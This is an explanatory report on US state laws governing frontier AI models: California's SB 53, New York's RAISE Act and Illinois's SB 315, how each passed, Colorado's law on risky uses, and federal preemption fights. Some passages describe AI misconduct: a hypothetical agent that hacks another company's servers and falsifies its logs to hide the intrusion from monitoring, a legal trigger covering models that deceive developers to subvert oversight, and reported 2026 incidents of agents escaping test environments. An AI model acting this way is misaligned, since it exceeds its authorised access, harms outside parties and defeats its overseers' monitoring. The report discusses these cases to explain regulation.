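# Laws restricting high-risk AI: how advocates reach policymakers with evidence and build public support

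## What do laws restricting high-risk AI require?

Laws restricting high-risk AI place extra duties or limits on the AI systems that legislators consider most dangerous. In the United States, the states have taken the lead because Congress has yet to pass a comparable statute. Three states now have laws aimed at the most capable AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) came first, in 2025. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed in December 2025, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Few of the about five hundred legislators in those three states are AI specialists, and companies, charities and volunteers compete to explain the subject to them.

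The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's people but about 40% of its AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026).

### Risky uses and risky models

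One of the two meanings of "high-risk" in this field depends on what people use the AI for. Software that ranks job applicants, approves loans or guides medical care can seriously harm someone even if it is crude, so the duties fall on whoever builds it or uses it for that purpose. Colorado passed the best-known American law of this kind in 2024.

In the other meaning, the danger lies in the model itself, so the duties fall on its developer. A very capable general model, usually called a frontier model, might help someone make a biological weapon or might carry out a cyberattack that nobody ordered, whatever purpose it was sold for. In *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the legislative-tracking firm MultiState contrasts bills on algorithmic discrimination, which bind any organisation that uses AI tools, with the RAISE Act, which binds the makers of the most powerful models.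 SB 53 and SB 315 also bind those makers. None of the three places duties on a bank that screens loan applications with a purchased chatbot.

Legislators have four main kinds of restriction to choose from:

- **Disclosure:** a company must publish its safety practices or report its accidents to the state.
- **Outside audit:** someone independent of the company must check its conduct.
- **Duties on particular uses:** an employer might have to test hiring software for bias, for example, or give a rejected applicant a way to appeal.
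- **Prohibition:** the law forbids a system or practice altogether. Proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities so far that people could not control it, belong here.

The three state laws consist almost entirely of disclosure. Illinois has added an audit.

### How a bill becomes law

In a US state, a legislator introduces a bill and it goes to a committee, where many bills fail. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes, and the other chamber then repeats the process (Nebraska alone has a single chamber). Both must pass the same text. The governor signs or vetoes the bill, and the legislature can override a veto with a supermajority, usually two-thirds. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's legislature passed and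 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York governors also use chapter amendments, in which the governor signs a bill after the legislature agrees to change it. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Congress follows the same basic process, but passing a bill there is harder. The House and Senate must pass the bill in identical form, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

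In the UK Parliament, a bill has a formal first reading, a second reading to debate its principle, a committee stage where members examine it line by line, a report stage and a third reading. It goes through these stages in both the House of Commons and the House of Lords, which send amendments back and forth until they agree, and the monarch then gives assent. The Lords can delay most bills from the Commons by about a year but cannot block them permanently. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable, so a bill without government support seldom passes.

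Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress can write a preemption clause into a statute, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with federal law or enters a field that Congress has reserved to itself. Under floor preemption, the federal rule displaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it cancels any city or county rule on catastrophic AI risk adopted since 1 January 2025.

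The three legislatures also let developers comply with a federal standard instead of the state's own if the state designates the federal one as equivalent. In California and New York, this applies to incident reporting. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits.

### What the three laws contain

All three laws use the same two size tests. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York adopted the revenue test only in its 2026 amendment, which replaced a definition based on computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

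The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The $1 billion figure is the same in all three texts, and the Illinois statute is a more reliable source than any press account that gives a different number.

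| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one, follow it and review it yearly | Same, with a description "in detail" | Same, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
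| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks | None in the Act | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
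| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

Each law centres on a safety framework, in which a large developer must describe how it handles ten topics. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects the model's weights (the trained numbers that make the model work) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer sets the thresholds and chooses the precautions. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the July 2025 version of SB 53 prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risk. But a large developer must follow the framework it writes, and can face a penalty for breaking it or for making a materially false statement about following it. The developer may change the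 framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Outsiders would otherwise know very little about a model that a company uses only internally.

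Illinois requires a large developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audit as the main departure from the California and New York laws.

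The whistleblower sections protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against these employees for reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. In California, employees can sue over retaliation, and if they show that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

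Only the state can seek penalties, and for failures to publish or report, it can seek them only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report an incident but faces no fine under these sections if it doesn't. The penalties are small even for large developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. Bad publicity may well deter such a company more than the fine.

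### An agent breaks into an outside system

Suppose that a developer above both thresholds learns, at nine in the morning on Monday 4 January 2027, that one of its agents (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) has broken into another company's servers. One might expect all three states to require a report. Whether they do depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is the same in all three laws and does not include a break-in as such. It has four triggers:

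1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

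On a plain reading of the laws, the developer would not have to report the incident in any of the three states if the agent broke in, copied some files and cost the victim $10 million without injuring anyone or deceiving the developer. An autonomous cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but $10 million is only a hundredth of the damage threshold.

Suppose the agent also falsified its activity logs to hide the intrusion from the developer's monitoring. The fourth trigger probably applies, though the company's lawyers could dispute whether the episode shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk. They might also argue that the episode is exempt because the agent was taking part in a hacking test. That argument looks weak, since the exemption covers tests designed to elicit the deception, not the hacking.

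If the staff have enough facts that Monday morning to reasonably believe this is a critical safety incident, the developer must report it to the New York office and to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general by nine on Thursday 7 January. The deadline for reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services is 19 January. The report gives the date, why the event qualifies and a short plain statement of what happened. If the agent had got into a hospital's systems and the incident posed an imminent risk of death, the developer would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

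A developer that discovered the same incident on 7 December 2026 would have to report it to California by 22 December, but not to New York or Illinois, because only California's law is in force on that date. California's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers also already apply. The public would probably not see the incident report, because all three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. It would see anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois.

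Other laws still apply to the company even without a reporting duty, because the California Legislature made SB 53's duties additional to existing ones. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

### What none of the three laws does

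None of the laws requires a licence to build or release a frontier model. None forbids the development of any model, sets a minimum safety standard, limits computing power or lets an official order a shutdown. A company could comply by publishing a framework that accepts a high level of risk and following it faithfully.

New York and Illinois bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers details such as the company's names, offices, owners and contact people, and neither statute lets officials refuse it on safety grounds. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by rule, so the state has some room to tighten its law without a new bill.

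New York came closest to a prohibition. According to MultiState, the 2025 bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The amended Act does not contain this ban.

There is a reasonable case for requiring only disclosure. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A safety test written into statute in 2025 might well be useless by 2027. The risk is that companies will promise little if the law only holds them to their own promises. Publishing the frameworks reduces this risk somewhat, since journalists and rival companies can compare them, but none of the three laws lets an official reject a weak framework.

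### California's next steps

California has begun to go beyond disclosure. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises two further laws that Newsom signed in autumn 2026. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Both laws build up a supply of qualified auditors, but the summary describes no requirement for developers to hire one, and mandatory testing is among Newsom's new proposals.

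He published those proposals on 18 November 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent evaluators would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

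CalMatters also reports that the deadline for incident reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, which now pick their own. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to keep the work. Illinois's ban on shared financial interests does not remove that pressure.

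These are recommendations, and California would need new legislation to carry them out. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through, according to Wiblin's podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which campaigns for the plan.

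## How did states pass these laws, and what was given up?

The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill stricter than the law their state has now. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024. New York's governor signed that state's bill, but only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. In Illinois, the sponsor gave up a stricter bill during negotiations, before either chamber voted on it. Colorado enacted strict duties on risky uses of AI in 2024, postponed them, and then replaced them before they applied to anyone.

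### California: a veto, an expert report and a second bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to develop. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered versions of these models that another company had spent at least $10 million modifying. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms. It also required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

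The vetoed bill would have required developers to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have had to be able to switch such a model off. The penalty for a violation that led to harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

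*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that much of Silicon Valley fought the bill, including ChatGPT maker OpenAI. San Francisco congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it as a threat to innovation, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, won some amendments and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing it. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in late August, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

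Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could make the public feel safer than it was, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. But he agreed that there was a problem to solve, and accepted that California might have to act alone, so long as its rules rested on "empirical evidence and science".

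Along with the veto, the governor's office announced other measures, including an expert group on frontier models led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Crouse, 2024, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. It favoured public disclosure of safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents, and outside evaluation of models, with legal protection for researchers who test them in good faith. It also advised against using computing power alone to decide which companies to cover.

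Wiener already had a smaller bill under way, SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added much of what the experts had recommended, and the bill then covered disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It only partly adopted their recommendation on outside evaluation, since a large developer must say how far outside evaluators took part but need not use any. The law also gives outside researchers no legal protection. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

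SB 53 dropped most of what had made SB 1047 strict. It has no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no audit requirement. It also leaves out the proposed Board of Frontier Models and the duties on companies that supply computing power. SB 53 penalises companies that breach its disclosure duties but creates no liability for harm a model causes. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry.

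Newsom's stated objections to the 2024 bill make it doubtful that evidence alone led him to sign SB 53. He had objected that the earlier bill applied only to very large models and took no account of where a model is deployed. Both are also true of SB 53, so if those faults had been decisive, he should have vetoed it too. The duties had changed far more than the scope. The expert report he had asked for may still have mattered, because it gave him a respectable reason to sign a bill from the same senator on the same subject. But it arrived together with the concessions, and one case cannot show which of them led him to sign.

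### New York: a strict bill that the governor rewrote

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. It passed in June 2025 by 119 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

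Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to decide, and she used the time to negotiate. California had meanwhile enacted SB 53, which gave her a finished text to work from. The amended RAISE Act adopts most of California's definitions and structure. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original ones. It also replaces the spending test with a revenue test, an important change for well-funded laboratories with no product to sell. Such a laboratory, if it spent $1 billion on training, would have been subject to every duty in the 2025 bill. Under the amended Act, it counts as a frontier developer but is exempt from the heavier duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

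New York did keep some things that California lacks, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

New York's governor signed the June bill in December, once the legislature agreed to weaken it. No veto or expert report came in between, so New York is better evidence than California that the content of the duties decided the outcome.

### Illinois: two company bills and a compromise

By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Under that bill, a developer with a published safety plan would not have been liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had caused the incident intentionally or recklessly. The protection also applied if a model helped someone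 build a biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI argued that the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that for highly dangerous activities the law typically ignores a company's state of mind, so a victim does not have to prove recklessness. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported SB 3261, which required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

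The Senate held two long hearings that month on nearly four dozen AI bills. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that much of the bargaining happened in private and that both companies hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, had been sponsoring the Senate version of Representative Daniel Didech's House bill, which also contained child protection duties. She moved to a narrower compromise, SB 315, because of what she called the "recommendations and red lines" from the talks.

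The compromise gave neither OpenAI nor Anthropic its preferred treatment of liability. SB 315 omits both the kind of liability shield OpenAI had wanted and the liability for harm to children that Anthropic had been willing to accept. An amendment states that the Act creates no civil liability, so victims cannot sue under it. They can still bring any claims they have under other law, such as negligence suits, which SB 3444 would have blocked in the largest disasters.

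SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill to amend the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act. An amendment replaced the whole text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Legislative leaders in Illinois often file placeholder bills to fill later, and this one had already passed a committee and two of its three Senate readings. Edly-Allen filed the new text on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it on 21 May and the House on 27 May, sixteen days after the text appeared. Edly-Allen announced the bill on 13 May, so an advocate who first heard of it then had two weeks to influence a text that the companies had been discussing for months.

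**The amendments.** The Senate adopted three more amendments before its vote. They drew on requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, as Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The changes:

- specified who may carry out an audit, what it must cover and how to protect trade secrets;
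- moved the start of the main duties from 2027 to 2028;
- added requirements to the safety framework;
- introduced disclosure statements and fees for large developers.

At least one change can be traced to John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, who complained in committee that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. A week later, the bill included qualifications for auditors. Curran voted for the amendment containing most of the changes, which the committee approved by 13 votes to 0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Committee Vote* (2026). He later became a co-sponsor.

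Two industry groups opposed the audit requirement. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called it an expensive burden for firms with few or no lawyers, but it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. His stronger arguments were that small companies building on open models might come to count as frontier developers, and that the $500 million threshold will cover more firms as the industry grows. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification to guide them.

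Didech talked to the House's legal staff about whether anyone could do the audits, and a working group of House Democrats researched the market. He told Capitol News Illinois that they found both specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do them, so the House kept the requirement. This addresses the worry about capacity but not TechNet's point about standards. The audit duty starts about nineteen months after the vote, which leaves some time to develop standards.

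The final votes on Illinois's SB 315 were 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to *IL SB0315*, LegiScan's copy of the legislature's record. The five opponents were all Republicans, according to the Washington news station WTOP. The House committee had approved the bill 12 to 0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2026). The only contested House vote in LegiScan's record was procedural. On 25 May members voted 66 to 29 to suspend a House rule, and the committee took up the bill the next day. Eleven Republicans, including the party's leaders in both chambers, eventually signed on to the bill, but only one of the eight senators among them did so before the Senate voted.

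OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. OpenAI later called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, said it supported the Illinois bill because matching laws in three large states would amount to a national standard while Congress failed to write one. Kudon, who opposed the audit, also wanted uniformity and complained that Illinois was breaking an understanding that all three states would follow the same framework in the first year. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the Act reserves AI regulation to the state, so Illinois cities lost the power to write stricter rules.

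Secure AI's policy director, Scott Wisor, used the companies' own publications as evidence. He told legislators that three leading developers had reported in their safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. A company lobbyist could hardly dispute the companies' own findings. No one can say whether this evidence changed any votes, because by then the largest companies were also asking legislators to vote yes.

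### Colorado: a broad law that did not last

Colorado's 2024 act, which Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored, regulated AI by use, covering software that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance or medical care. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The users, mostly employers, lenders and landlords, also had to run a risk management programme, assess the software's effects, explain an unfavourable decision to the person concerned and offer an appeal.

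When Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, he asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They tried in spring 2025 but could not agree. In a special session that August, they delayed its start from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then sued the state, and so did the US Justice Department, which a December 2025 presidential order had directed to challenge state AI laws.

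No court ruled on either suit. The legislature rewrote the act first, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected, Broadband Breakfast reports in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

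The courts never ruled on the suits, so Colorado's retreat is not evidence that they were legally sound. The suits also do not explain the whole retreat, because Polis had wanted changes from the day he signed the act, and legislators had voted to delay it months before the Justice Department received its order. The suits probably hastened the end of a law that already had too few defenders. The act covered banks, hospitals, schools and property companies, so many organisations had a reason to want it weaker. The frontier laws place their heavier duties on a handful of companies, and some of those companies lobbied for the laws.

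Colorado's experience also complicates Newsom's case against SB 1047. He had faulted that bill for not accounting for high-risk settings and critical decisions, but Colorado's law regulated both and fared worse.

### Did the laws pass because they required little?

| | Stricter version | What became of it | What the final law lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 (2024) | Governor vetoed it | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, shutdown capability, yearly audit, oversight board |
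| New York | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Governor negotiated a rewrite | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, penalties of $10 million and $30 million |
| Illinois | SB 3261 and its House counterpart (2026) | Senate sponsor moved to SB 315 | Child protection plans, liability for harm to children |
| Colorado | 2024 act on risky uses | Legislature delayed and then replaced it | Many of the original testing and safety duties |

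The successful bills shared several features, but few of these explain much alone. Only California had a veto and an expert report, though New York and Illinois benefited indirectly when they borrowed California's text. Covering only a narrow class of companies can't be enough, because SB 1047 did that too and was vetoed, but it may still be close to necessary, given what happened in Colorado. Copying helped in New York and Illinois, where legislators could point to an existing law and companies could reuse work they had to do anyway, but California had nothing to copy when it passed SB 53.

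The remaining, less flattering explanation is that the bills passed because they required little, and there is good evidence for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before any state demanded one, so the central duty in these laws made an existing practice mandatory. In California and New York, the governor signed after the burdensome provisions had been removed. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that SB 315 reflected what lawmakers believed was "politically achievable" and that its requirements were modest relative to the technology.

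The explanation works much better for governors than for legislatures, though. California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by more than three to one with OpenAI against it, and the original RAISE Act lost a single vote in the New York Senate. Legislators in both states were willing to go further than the law they ended up with. (Some may have voted yes in the expectation that the governor would soften the bill, which would make these majorities less impressive than they look.)

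Bills that require little of developers can still fail. In Illinois, SB 3444 would have demanded less of developers than SB 315 and protected them from lawsuits, and OpenAI supported it. Experts told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass, and the legislature chose the stricter SB 315. Lawmakers kept that bill's audit requirement over the objections of two industry groups, and the bill passed the House without a no vote. In Utah, a transparency bill failed the same year after the White House opposed it.

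These laws seem to have passed when the largest developers could accept them. That usually meant light duties, but the companies also wanted things that a weak bill alone would not give them, above all the same rules in every state. They also disagreed with one another. Anthropic backed a version in Illinois with more duties than the one that passed, so the sponsors never faced a united industry. The audit probably survived because of this division and because it tests whether each company complies with a framework it wrote itself.

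Four states are too few to settle the matter, especially since company support, borrowed text and lighter duties tended to occur together. No state has passed a costly frontier bill over the opposition of both OpenAI and Anthropic and had its governor sign it unchanged. Such a case would be strong evidence against this account.

Whether the concessions were worth making depends on what comes next. Iwry worries that modest standards will "get locked in as the long-term norm". California is the first test, and early signs there suggest otherwise. In November 2026, Newsom proposed the shutdown requirement he had rejected in 2024, though his proposals are not yet law. The 2026 attacks by AI agents probably influenced him more than anything in SB 53, but that law had already given the state a list of duties for covered developers to build on.

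## Can the federal government override state AI laws?

Congress can override state AI laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The president and federal agencies have tried to curb these laws without a new statute, but they have much less power to do so. The dispute matters to advocates because it determines whether their work in the states lasts. For example, one clause in a federal statute could cancel Illinois's audit rule before the first audit begins.

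### What it takes to displace a state law

Preemption is express when a federal statute contains a preemption clause. It is implied when a court finds that a state law conflicts with federal law or regulates a field reserved for the federal government. Implied preemption usually involves a conflict, either because a company cannot obey both laws or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

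A state rule does not normally conflict with a federal one just because it is stricter. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a company that met New York's 72-hour deadline would comply with both laws. A federal order to keep the incident secret for a month would conflict with New York's rule, because the company could not obey both.

The federal government can preempt state AI laws only through a statute or through a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to make. An executive order directs the president's officials, and a policy statement explains how an agency interprets its existing powers, but neither binds a state legislature. No federal statute yet governs the safety of frontier models, so California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it have little federal law to conflict with.

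### The ten-year moratorium

Congressional Republicans made the first serious attempt in 2025, when they added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. If passed, it would have worked, because it would have been part of a statute. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, except laws that made AI easier to use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It therefore covered hiring software and chatbots as well as frontier models, and it didn't replace the state rules with federal ones.

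The moratorium was so broad that it drew opposition from many kinds of groups. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned against preemption, said the opponents also included social conservatives, parents' rights groups, doctors and child safety groups, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The group argued that states would lose civil rights, consumer and safety protections and get no federal ones in return. It wanted Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed.

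Negotiators shortened the ban from ten years to five, but the compromise failed. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the clause, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Opposition to preemption itself was weaker than that margin suggests, because senators were voting on one very broad clause. Within five months President Trump was demanding a single federal standard, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, was planning to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed.

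### Orders, frameworks and statements

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, namely its "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks.

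Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, answered that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. He is right that the order does not void any statute, but it can force a state to pay lawyers to defend its law, and the state may lose broadband money in the meantime. The task force can also argue, without relying on a federal AI statute, that a state law violates the Constitution, for instance by burdening trade between states.

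Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, separately objected to the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force. House Republican leaders and the administration hoped to attach preemption of state AI laws to a package of children's online safety bills that might attract Democratic votes, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. EPIC said the framework offered little protection.

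The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This nearly restates the general rule, and the hard part is identifying the federal scheme and the conflict. Colorado had already replaced its original act seven weeks before the vote. EPIC told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law. A court might still adopt the FTC's reasoning. Until one does, companies can use the statement to argue that a state law is preempted, but it does not exempt them from that law.

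### The June draft: a three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, Congress would adopt most of the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. In exchange, states would give up their power to regulate how companies develop AI models.

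The draft's freeze would cover any state or local law "specifically" aimed at model development and would expire after three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. States could still regulate the use of AI, and people could still bring ordinary lawsuits for damages. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a federally licensed auditor every six months. Unlike Illinois's auditors, these auditors would assess whether a company's precautions were adequate. The audit requirement would also lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026).

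Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two industry associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, were among the groups that questioned the freeze. The Democrats who lead their party's House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

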